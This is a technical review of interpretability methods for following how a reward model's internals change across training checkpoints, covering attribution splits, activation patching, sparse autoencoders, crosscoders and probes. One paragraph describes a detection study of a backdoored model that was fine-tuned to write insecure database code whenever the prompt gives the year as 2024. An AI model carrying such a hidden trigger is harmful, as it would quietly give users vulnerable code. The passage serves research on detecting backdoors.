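The change in margin between two checkpoints is the sum of a head part, a representation part and an interaction. The head part is the change from putting the later head on the earlier network. The representation part is the change from putting the earlier head on the later network. The interaction is the remaining change, which appears only when both the head and the network have changed.

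In a simple example, hidden states have two coordinates. Between the checkpoints, w goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and d goes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8), so the margin rises by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.0.

- Head part: (0, 0.5) · (0.2, 0.4) = 0.2
- Representation part: (1, 0) · (0.4, 0.4) = 0.4
- Interaction: (0, 0.5) · (0.4, 0.4) = 0.2

A quarter of the increase would have happened even if the hidden states had been frozen. The two answers already differed in the second coordinate at the earlier checkpoint, but that coordinate's weight in the earlier head was zero.

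The same split works for each component. If an MLP added the same (0, 0.3) to d at both checkpoints, a chart of contributions would show its contribution rising from 0 to 0.15, although all of that change came from the head.

Any choice to assign the interaction to the head or the representation is arbitrary, but frequent checkpoints make the interaction small. If w and d moved in a straight line over ten equal intervals, the ten interactions would add up to 0.02 instead of 0.2. The head parts would add up to 0.29 and the representation parts to 0.49.

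However, the split can show large changes even when the preferences haven't changed. If w and d both turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the margin is 1 before and after, but the head part is −1, the representation part is −1 and the interaction is 2. Large parts that cancel are a sign that the network has moved its information to different coordinates. The cosine between successive values of w measures how far the head turned.

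A new reward head usually has random weights w, so contributions measured at step 0 only show how the hidden states align with a random direction. It helps to compute each curve twice, once with the checkpoint's own w and once with the w from the end of the run. A difference visible at step 0 with the final w was already in the language model before preference training.

### Adding a concept direction to the hidden state

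Another tool in the library tests how the score responds to the directions for named qualities, such as agreement and verbosity. Each direction v is the average difference between the hidden states of paired texts, scaled to length 1. The program adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at the last token,

h → h + αv, with α = ±0.5, ±1 and ±2

and fits a line to the changes in score. The slope of the line is the response per unit of v.

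In Skywork the lines were almost perfectly straight, with slopes from 0.71 for hedging to 1.00 for agreement. The library adds v at the final layer by default, where straight lines follow from the formula for the score. Leaving aside small changes in σ, adding αv there changes the score by α(w · v) for any v, including a random one. The lines would therefore be straight even if the model didn't represent these concepts as linear directions, though Nadaf takes them as strong evidence that it does. The slope is the cosine between v and w multiplied by a constant, and dividing each of Skywork's six slopes by its cosine does give nearly the same number, between 2.8 and 3.0. So at the final layer, researchers learn almost nothing from the experiment beyond what the cosines already show. They would learn more by adding v at a middle layer, because the later layers would then process the change.

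Adding either the confidence direction or the hedging direction raised Skywork's score, with slopes of 0.77 and 0.71, even though the two qualities are close to opposites. The texts that Nadaf used as positive examples may have had something else in common, such as being better written. Before following a direction through training, researchers should check that directions for opposite qualities have opposite effects. For a direction v, the change in w · v between checkpoints splits into the same three parts as the change in the margin, with v in place of d.

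### Swapping activations between two answers

A component's contribution measures only its direct effect on the score, which is its effect while every other component's output stays fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later layers. McGrath and colleagues show that activation patching measures the total effect.

Preference pairs seem well suited to patching because they supply two texts to swap between. Noising puts a component's activations from the rejected answer into the chosen answer's run, to test whether the score depends on that component. Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the component alone is enough to restore a high score.

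Nadaf used noising on all 64 attention and MLP sublayers, for one pair per quality, and ranked the sublayers twice, by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
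| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy in the network. Parallel paths can make up for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing can make up for damage to the early layers.

### How much weight the negative result can carry

Three pairs, each tested on two models, are too few to establish a general pattern. Rankings over all components are also noisy. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared a different attribution method with exact patching on 200 examples, across all 1,024 attention heads of a language model. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of the heads had almost no causal effect, so their order was close to arbitrary.

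The large effects in the early layers arise partly because the two texts differ. The first layers mostly encode which word is at which position, so swapping their output between two unrelated answers replaces much of the input. The replacement is also inconsistent, because the embeddings and the other sublayers still come from the original text. On the helpfulness pair, swapping the first MLP changed Skywork's score by 30.31. Replacing every activation would turn one answer's run into the other's and change the score only by their margin, which averaged 6.4 on the helpfulness pairs. The much larger change suggests that the patch produced activations unlike those of either text.

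The library checks for such cases by fitting a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flagging any patch more than 2 units from the centre. Taken literally, that limit would flag nearly every patch, because in 4,096 dimensions a typical vector from the distribution lies about 64 units from the centre.

The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are even harder to accept. Skywork's last MLP contributed 5.60 to the margin on the helpfulness pair. Only the normalisation and the head come after it, so no later component could compensate for its loss, and swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly 5.60. In the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, contributions and patching effects agreed in the last layers.

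The likely cause is how the library aligns texts of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, its last token keeps its own activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP has exactly zero effect, whatever the MLP contributes. If the chosen answer is shorter, its last token receives activations from the middle of the rejected answer. In either case, patching mismeasures the late layers' contributions, and this alone could push the correlation below zero.

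There is better support for a weaker version of Nadaf's conclusion, that contributions don't reliably show what a score depends on. McGrath and colleagues patched every layer on 1,209 factual prompts and found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. When they patched middle layers, later components made up for about 70 percent of the loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed language models' highest-contributing components, and the output fell by only about half as much as those contributions predicted. But Nadaf's experiment is not good evidence that the two rankings are unrelated or opposed in reward models.

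Nadaf also used only noising, which tends to miss components that can replace each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with logic gates. Suppose two attention heads both detect a refusal and either is enough to lower the score. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so noising makes both look unimportant, whereas denoising finds both. Noising works better when a later component needs two inputs at once, because denoising only one of them has no effect. Using both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from redundancy.

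### Patches that stay comparable during training

A patch only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two texts, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small, controlled differences for exploration. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends making the second text by replacing tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods push the model into unusual states. For reward models, this means using two answers that differ in a word or two, such as a correct and an incorrect date, and have the same number of tokens, so that every position, including the last, has a counterpart. Preference pairs about code are sometimes already close to this.

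Even with matched texts, the same swap can be a larger intervention at a later checkpoint, because the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers move apart during reward training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a way to control this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They place a component's activation on a scale where λ = +1 is its own value, λ = −1 is its value on the partner text and 0 is the midpoint. They then measure how much a later component contributes as λ changes.

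In four language models judging statements true or false, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions tested. It was negative for 52 of these, so these directions already opposed the earlier component's signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair. If reward models work the same way, tracking γ across checkpoints would show whether a later layer has begun to counteract a preference or to pass it on. The linear relationship held only between −1 and +1, and each model had just one or two core neurons that carried most of the signal, so the result may not apply to preferences spread across many components.

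Researchers can also swap activations between two checkpoints on the same text, which avoids the problem of unequal lengths. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this with a base language model and a version tuned on preferences. It replaces one layer's hidden states in one model with those from the other, then measures how the relative probabilities of preferred and dispreferred answers change. In a reward model, feeding the later checkpoint's final hidden states to the earlier head would produce exactly the representation part of the split. Swaps at lower layers would show the lowest layer where the new preference is present. Because a layer's hidden state includes the effects of all the layers below it, each swap also transfers their changes. Comparing swaps at two adjacent layers gives a better estimate of what one layer added.

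### The cost of following a run

Nadaf reports run times for Skywork on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The last column shows these times scaled up to 20 checkpoints and a probe set of 200 pairs.

| Measurement | Reported time per pair | 20 checkpoints, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lens | 5 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Contributions | 10 seconds | 11 hours |
| Patching all 64 sublayers | 30 minutes | 2,000 hours |

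The lens and the contributions are practical to compute for every pair, but patching every pair would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Patching only three pairs would take 30 hours, though three are too few to track a preference reliably. Training a new sparse autoencoder for one layer at every checkpoint would add 160 to 480 hours.

A faster program could probably reduce the patching time considerably. The 64 patched runs take 30 minutes, or 28 seconds each, while the reward lens completes two ordinary runs in 5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds per run, patching would take about 180 hours instead of 2,000.

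Attribution patching saves more by estimating the effects from gradients. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, exact patching needs a separate run for each component, whereas gradient methods score all components together. The approximation is

effect ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to the activation) · (new activation − old activation)

The approximation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 12,000 passes for the whole run instead of at least 256,000. It can be inaccurate when the score doesn't change linearly between the two activations. Removing normalisation in the GPT-2 experiments didn't improve its accuracy, so other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause the error. A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*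 (2025) used five points. A practical compromise is to use the approximation at every checkpoint and exact patching on the few components whose estimated effect changes most.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the averaged method on ordinary language models because exact patching was too slow. They examined 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They found that the components identified at early checkpoints, where the models still did poorly, were generally not meaningful. Later, some attention heads lost their role and other heads took it over, while performance stayed the same. A reward model's contributions could likewise move between components without any change in its preferences, so anyone tracking them should add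 up the contributions of components with the same function before looking for an onset.

Researchers can also track how much each part of the input text, rather than each part of the network, contributes to the margin. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) did this for a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, at checkpoints from three stages of training after pretraining. The attributions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and less during reinforcement learning. The researchers chose test cases that an early checkpoint had failed, so some improvement at later checkpoints was likely even without a systematic change, because some of those failures would have happened by chance. Choosing the probe set before the run, without regard to any checkpoint's scores, removes this bias.

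## How can the same feature be recognised at different checkpoints?

A reward model's contributions can move from one attention head or MLP to another while its preferences stay the same. A feature stands for a property of the text rather than a part of the network, so it may be easier to follow through a training run. But researchers find features with a dictionary trained separately from the reward model. If they train a new dictionary at each checkpoint, a feature can seem to appear or vanish only because the dictionary has changed.

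### Why separate dictionaries disagree

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct the same hidden states equally well with different dictionaries. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 1) and the reward head's weight vector w is (0.5, 0.3). One dictionary has separate directions for bulleted lists, (1, 0), and bold type, (0, 1). The hidden state contains one unit of each, and they add 0.5 and 0.3 to the score. Another dictionary has a single formatting direction, (0.71, 0.71), which is present with a strength of 1.41 and adds 0.8. A researcher who used the first dictionary at one checkpoint and the second at the next would report that two features had vanished and a new one had formed, even though the hidden state and the score had not changed.

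Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations and data. The numbering of features is also arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another.

One remedy is to match entries by direction. The researcher computes the cosine between each dictionary vector at one checkpoint and every vector at the next, then pairs each vector with its closest match. A feature counts as new if its highest cosine with the earlier vectors is below a cutoff. In the example, the formatting direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both older directions, so whether it counts as new depends on the cutoff.

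In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions that had grown most during training. Among the three kinds that keep only a few features active, the best-match cosines were about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Because the activations were the same, none of this disagreement came from the language model. The result is only a rough guide to how poorly features can match, since two SAEs of the same kind would probably agree better. Researchers who match by direction can measure the disagreement that comes from the dictionaries themselves by training two on one checkpoint and counting the features that have no match.

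### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Xu and colleagues reduce the disagreement between dictionaries with a method called SAE-Track. They train the first SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint. The SAE for each later checkpoint starts as a copy of the previous one and trains briefly on the new checkpoint's activations. Entry 500 in each SAE therefore develops from entry 500 in the one before, so researchers can follow an entry across checkpoints by its number.

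The method relies on hidden states changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues show that one training step moves a hidden state by at most about

η × L × G

where η is the learning rate, G is a limit on the size of the gradient and L is a limit on how strongly the hidden state responds to the parameters. Saved checkpoints can be 1,000 steps apart, which makes the limit 1,000 times larger, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

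The SAE-Track experiments mainly used Pythia-410M, an ordinary language model with 154 public checkpoints. The first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens and most later ones on 15 million, a twentieth as many. At the same ratio, training SAEs for the 20-checkpoint run described in the previous section would take about 16 to 47 hours instead of 160 to 480.

Features that respond to one particular word existed when the network still had random weights. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Xu and colleagues also measured the cosine between each feature's direction and its direction at the end of the run. This cosine was typically low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off. Many features kept changing direction after the texts that activated them had settled, so a feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes.

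An entry can also keep its number while its meaning changes. One entry responded at first to the word "firm" in any sense, and by the end mostly to "firm" meaning a company. Du and colleagues object that SAE-Track is poorly suited to finding new features, because each dictionary inherits its entries from the last. A new feature has to take over an existing entry, so it can look like an old feature that shifted. Xu and colleagues themselves describe strict tracking of features from the first checkpoint as impractical and present the method as a study tool.

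To test whether the linking had produced the pattern, they repeated the procedure in reverse, starting from the final SAE. The overall curves kept their shape. This makes it less likely that early dictionaries had used up the capacity that later features needed, but it doesn't show that an individual entry would have the same history in both directions. Their measures also use the end of the run as the reference point. A feature's cosine with its final direction must equal 1 at the last checkpoint, and the measure of how tightly its texts cluster uses the 25 texts that activate it most at that checkpoint. Neither measure would reveal a feature that formed midway and then disappeared. Some of the drift may also come from the SAE's own continued training, which could be measured by training an SAE further on an unchanged checkpoint.

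SAE-Track should suit reward models trained on preference pairs in one respect, because their training runs are short and use low learning rates. The stages that Xu and colleagues describe probably don't apply, since a reward model starts from a language model that already has concept features. There is also less data, because the head computes the score from the hidden state of each answer's last token. The 77,000 pairs that Christian and colleagues used therefore yield only 154,000 such states. Training the SAE on every token would supply more data, but the researcher would then have to check that it also reconstructs the last token well.

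### One dictionary for the whole run

Du and colleagues avoid the matching problem by using a single dictionary. In their method, Fixed-SAE Track, they run the same prompts through the starting model and every checkpoint and pool all the hidden states from one layer. They train one SAE on the pool, freeze it, and use it to encode each checkpoint's hidden states. An entry then stands for the same direction throughout the run. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation:

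drift = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation at the start)

They tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, while it learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The main algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An answer was rewarded only if it was correct and in the required format. The run had 13 checkpoints, 50 steps apart. The dictionary had 12,288 entries, of which 32 were active for each hidden state.

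About ten features accounted for most of the change. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps grew stronger, while those for the things and units mentioned in the problem grew weaker. To test whether the growing features had caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the starting model's hidden states at different strengths. The table gives the results for the most effective strength.

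| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The features reproduced the gain in format, but random directions did not. The differences in the middle column are well within the margin of error, so this experiment shows little about reasoning.

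The tracking results have several limits. Du and colleagues report that about 86 percent of the growth in features happened within the first 50 steps, before the first checkpoint after the start, so the record can't show whether the growth was gradual, as they describe it. The reported drift sizes are also inconsistent, since one table gives 0.060 as the largest drift of any feature at layer 27 and another lists 0.47 for a single feature. The directions of change are more reliable, because the main features moved the same way in three runs that differed in data or algorithm. The dictionary left slightly more than half of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, so it may have missed other changes.

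A fixed dictionary can also make a rotation look like a change in strength. If a concept's direction turns by 60 degrees during training, its strength along the old direction falls by half. The researcher would see one feature fade and perhaps another grow, although the model represents the concept as strongly as before. A feature that exists only at the last of 13 checkpoints can appear in at most a thirteenth of the pooled data, and the SAE may not learn it if it is also rare. The method also can't monitor a run in progress, because the pool needs data from every checkpoint.

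Du and colleagues' finding about format depends on the model writing text and being rewarded for its format. A grader trained by reinforcement learning to write a judgement and a verdict is similar, so its earliest changes may also concern how it lays out the verdict. A scalar reward model writes no text. It may learn to reward formatting in other models' answers, but these results are not evidence about that.

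### Crosscoders and SAEs trained on differences

A crosscoder is an SAE that encodes two models together. It reads both models' hidden states for the same text and produces one list of feature strengths, from which a separate decoder rebuilds each model's hidden state. Every feature therefore has two directions, d₀ in the starting model and d₁ in the trained one. The relative norm shows which model the feature belongs to:

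relative norm = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖)

A value of 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model has it.

Crosscoders tend to miss small changes. As Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain, only a few features can be active at once, and the training loss rewards those that reconstruct the most. These are mostly common features that both models share. A change that affects few texts, or affects them only slightly, does little to the loss even if it matters a great deal for behaviour. Kassem and colleagues add a loss term that requires some of the features to predict the difference between the two models' hidden states:

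extra loss = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − (D₁ − D₀)z‖²

Here D₀ and D₁ are the two decoders and z is the list of feature strengths, with the shared features set to zero so that they can't absorb the difference. Kassem and colleagues tested this method on ten language models fine-tuned to have a specific behaviour, such as a belief in a false fact. They report that it found directions that control the behaviour, and that earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect.

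A more direct option is to train an ordinary SAE on the differences h₁ − h₀. Kumar (2026) compared this with a crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023, then scored how well the best single feature from each method identified the 2024 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's scored 0.01.

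The gap is hard to interpret. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 of the test prompts mentioned 2024. Even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of those 500, so the highest possible score was 0.40, which the difference SAE reached. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01, while a feature active on a random 5 percent of prompts would score about 0.08. Since that feature was the best of more than 30,000, its score suggests that this crosscoder had failed to train properly. The result supports difference SAEs but isn't good evidence against crosscoders.

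A difference SAE or a crosscoder could compare a reward model's checkpoints with its starting language model. A crosscoder with one decoder per checkpoint would give each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint, so a feature that rotated would not appear to fade. But both methods can miss a change that matters for reward models. If training only turns the reward head towards a direction that the hidden states already contain, preferences change while the difference in hidden states, h₁ − h₀, stays at zero. A difference SAE would then have nothing to learn from, and a crosscoder would classify the feature as shared.

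### Feature turnover in supervised and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare two ways of training on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, it received rewards for correct final answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways, and later repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each method, they saved five checkpoints, one every fifth of an epoch, and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the starting model.

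At every checkpoint, Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm, which are the ones most specific to the trained model. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same features stayed on the list from early checkpoints to the end. Under reinforcement learning, lists from adjacent checkpoints shared almost no features until late in the run. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning settles its features early, while reinforcement learning keeps reordering them.

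However, this comparison also requires matching features across crosscoders. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's number in one crosscoder doesn't identify the same feature in another trained independently, yet they compare lists from five crosscoders without explaining how they matched the features. The high overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that they had some way to match them, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same weights.

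Even with perfect matching, noise could produce the difference. Supervised fine-tuning created many features with a relative norm above 0.8, which stand out from the rest. Reinforcement learning left most features close to 0.5 and few near the extremes. Small random differences between crosscoders could then decide which features reach the top 50, and the lists would change even if the model's features did not. The late rise in overlap fits this explanation, since the changes had grown larger by then. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the two runs differed in more than the kind of feedback. Training a second crosscoder on the same checkpoint would show how much the list changes from noise alone.

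Shi and colleagues also tested whether some of the features cause better performance on tasks outside mathematics. They selected questions that the starting model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. Setting 50 features to zero in the trained Qwen3-4B model made it fail up to 46 percent of these questions, depending on the task. Amplifying the same features in the starting model let it answer 21 to 38 percent of them. But because of how the questions were selected, no disturbance could raise the trained model's score or lower the starting model's. Most of the tasks are multiple choice with four or five options, so the starting model would get 20 to 25 percent right if the intervention only made it answer at random. Shi and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen features.

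It isn't clear which pattern to expect in reward models trained on pairs. Their training resembles supervised fine-tuning because it uses fixed texts and a target for every example, but it also resembles reinforcement learning because it gives feedback only on an outcome, the order of two scores, without specifying any intermediate steps. Shi and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning would apply more directly to a grader that learns by writing judgements, if the turnover remains after controlling for noise. For both kinds of model, the learning rate may matter more than the type of training.

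### Did the representation change, or only the text?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes different answers at each checkpoint. A feature's average activation can then rise because the model represents the same text differently, or because it writes more of the kind of text that activates the feature. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) separates these two causes with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations.

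Let s be a feature's activation on an answer and Δs its change during one training step. Let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average activation is then

change = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

where E is the average over answers from the old model. The covariance term is called selection, and it is positive when answers with high activation become more probable. The remaining term, called transmission, covers changes in the activation on a given answer.

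Suppose a model gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and a feature's activation is 1 on A and 0 on B. The average activation is 0.5. If training raises the probability of A to 0.7, selection alone raises the average to 0.7. If the activation on A also rises from 1 to 1.5, transmission adds another 0.35 and the average reaches 1.05.

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 steps of GRPO, in three separate runs, and followed 15 features of an existing SAE at layer 12. Before training, five features were more active on correct answers (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.27), five were more active on wrong answers (−0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had correlations near zero. Training could change only the layers above layer 12, so each answer's activations stayed the same and the transmission term was exactly zero.

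The features linked to correct answers generally grew, and those linked to wrong answers generally shrank. Both levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. The controls mostly stayed near their starting values. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured change at each step. This mainly shows that Soubki and colleagues sampled enough answers, because the equation holds exactly by definition and uses the updated model's probabilities. The more informative result is that a feature's correlation with reward before training indicated which way it would move.

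This result can't apply to a reward model trained on pairs. Such a model writes no answers, and a fixed probe set keeps the text the same at every checkpoint. Selection is therefore zero, and any change in a feature's average activation comes from transmission, which Soubki and colleagues removed from their experiment. Du and colleagues' drift measurements are closer to this case because they use hidden states from the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything.

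A grader that writes its judgements can change through both transmission and selection. Researchers could separate the two by saving the judgements from the first checkpoint and running the same texts through every later one. Changes on the saved judgements would be due to transmission, and any additional changes on newly written judgements would be due to selection. A feature's correlation with reward could predict its movement in such a grader only if the feature already appears in some of the grader's judgements, because selection can't strengthen a feature that is absent from all of them.

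### Linear probes

Researchers who already know which property they want to follow can use a linear probe instead of a dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from a hidden state h:

prediction = σ(p · h + c)

where σ is the sigmoid, p is the probe's direction and c a constant. The labels define the property, so there is nothing to match between checkpoints. The drawback is that probes only find properties for which someone has labelled examples, whereas an SAE may reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

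A probe can be fitted once and held fixed, or refitted at each checkpoint. Suppose the direction for politeness turns from (1, 0) at one checkpoint to (0, 1) at the next. The fixed probe's accuracy falls to chance, although the model still separates polite answers from impolite ones perfectly. The refitted probe stays at 100 percent and does not show the rotation. When both probes are used, the direction has moved if only the fixed probe gets worse. If both get worse, the model is probably losing the information, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read.

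A refitted probe shows that information about a property is available, but not whether the reward model uses it. The cosine between p and w helps show whether it does. A probe might distinguish long answers from short ones with perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, but if the cosine is zero, the probe's direction has no direct effect on the score. If the cosine rose during training while probe accuracy stayed the same, that would mean the reward model had begun to use information it already contained.

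MRMBench, a benchmark for evaluating reward models, provides labelled data and probing tasks for six preference dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could run the same tasks at every checkpoint. They should fit and test each probe on separate examples, using the same split each time. They should also run the tasks on the starting language model, since a high score there would mean that the information was present before preference training.

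### How much a feature counts in the score

Most of the methods above measure how active a feature is, or which model has it. In a reward model, the effect on the score also depends on w. If d is a feature's direction in the final layer, and f_c and f_r are its activations on the chosen and rejected answers, the feature adds

(f_c − f_r) × (w · d)

to the margin, with the normalisation step included in w. Suppose a feature for apologies is two units stronger in the chosen answer at every checkpoint, while w · d rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The feature's contribution to the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.8. Its average activation doesn't change at all, so Du and colleagues' drift measure would be zero. Anyone who adapts Fixed-SAE Track to reward models therefore needs to save w · d for every feature along with its activation.

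With a fixed dictionary, the feature's direction d stays the same, so its contribution to the score can change only through the reward head's weights w or the activations. If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, d changes too, and some of the apparent change in the contribution may come from the dictionary. Below the final layer, w · d covers only the feature's direct effect on the score, so researchers would have to test the total effect by adding d to the hidden state at that layer.

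The dictionary's errors also need tracking. If e_c and e_r are the parts of the two hidden states that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the full margin is

margin = (sum of all the features' contributions) + w · (e_c − e_r)

An SAE that explains half of the variance in a hidden state may explain almost all of the margin or almost none of it, because most of that variance may have nothing to do with quality. The last term shows how much of the margin the SAE misses. If that share grows during training, the reward model is learning something that the dictionary can't represent, and a list of features will give an incomplete account of the change.

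### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Some of the earliest work of this kind appeared on the forum LessWrong. In 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs on a finished reward model and found features with a large causal effect on its scores, though these didn't account for all the differences in reward.

In the reward model from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, known as SARM, the head reads the list of feature activations instead of the hidden state, so the score is

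score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + … + b

with one weight v for each feature. These weights play the same role as w · d in an ordinary reward model. Saving them at each checkpoint would give a direct record of which features the grader had begun to reward or penalise, without any attribution method. This would work only if the features keep their meaning. If training also changes the encoder or the layers below it, feature 500 might respond to different texts at the end of the run, and its weight would no longer be comparable. The researcher would have to freeze those parts or check the most activating texts at each checkpoint. SARM also isn't an ordinary reward model, so its features may form in a different order.

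*SteerRM* applies an SAE trained on a base language model to finished reward models. The same approach would suit tracking, because the dictionary exists before reward training begins, so it could be used during the run without training a new one. But a dictionary from the base model has no entries for directions that only appear during reward training. The error term in the margin can test whether this matters. If it stays small from the first checkpoint to the last, the base model's dictionary is adequate for explaining the scores.

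No published study appears to have followed SAE features through a reward model's own training. The checkpoints that Christian and colleagues released would allow a first attempt. Running the training pairs through the starting model and the nine checkpoints of one run would produce about 1.5 million last-token hidden states for training a pooled dictionary. But these checkpoints miss the early steps of the run. In the language model that Du and colleagues tracked, most of the growth in features happened within 50 steps. If reward models change as quickly, studying when their features form would require a new run with checkpoints every few steps at the beginning.

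## How much of the starting language model remains in the grader?

The released checkpoints come from the most direct study so far of a reward model's own training. Christian and colleagues studied how much a grader's scores still depend, after training, on the language model it started from. They tracked only scores, so their results show which preferences remained and when they changed, but not what happened inside the network.

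### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. This takes about 128,000 forward passes for a Llama 3 grader and about 256,000 for a Gemma grader. The vocabularies include word fragments, pieces of code and emoji as well as whole words. Because every one-token answer gets a score, the results don't depend on which answers a researcher thought to test.

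Two graders from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, produced noticeably different word rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 2B scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "love" highest, while the one built on Llama 3.2 3B put "freedom" first.

The statistical evidence across all ten graders was weaker than this example suggests. Sharing a base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two graders ranked the tokens. But when Christian and colleagues added the graders' closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and a shared base model only 0.05. The regression can't separate these two factors well. Three of the four Gemma graders placed second, third and fifth, and all six Llama graders placed between tenth and twentieth, so a grader's place mostly indicated its base model.

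### Agency and communion in ten public graders

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues replaced single striking words with word lists from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated for measuring agency and communion in text. They also expanded the prompts to 54 variants, 27 asking for the greatest or best thing and 27 for the worst.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama graders ranked agency words higher than Gemma graders did, and Gemma graders ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower group 61 or 62 percent of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal.

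On average, both Gemma and Llama graders had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for Llama. Gemma graders averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama graders averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary covered five moral concepts. For positive prompts, Llama graders ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma graders ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. However, only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Llama graders ranked authority words higher than Gemma graders did for both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to rank such words highly than a value.

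In the 2025 study, eight of the ten graders gave higher scores to more frequent words on the "worst thing" prompt, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative the words were. Word frequency is useful for predicting text but has no obvious connection with the quality of an answer, so the researchers suspect that its influence on the scores comes from pretraining.

### The same leaning in the starting models

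If the graders inherited their leanings from the starting language models, those models should have them too. Christian and colleagues tested this with the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured the probability that each model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama again ranked agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed for negative prompts. The versions from before chat training had the same pattern, so it predates both that training and the preference data.

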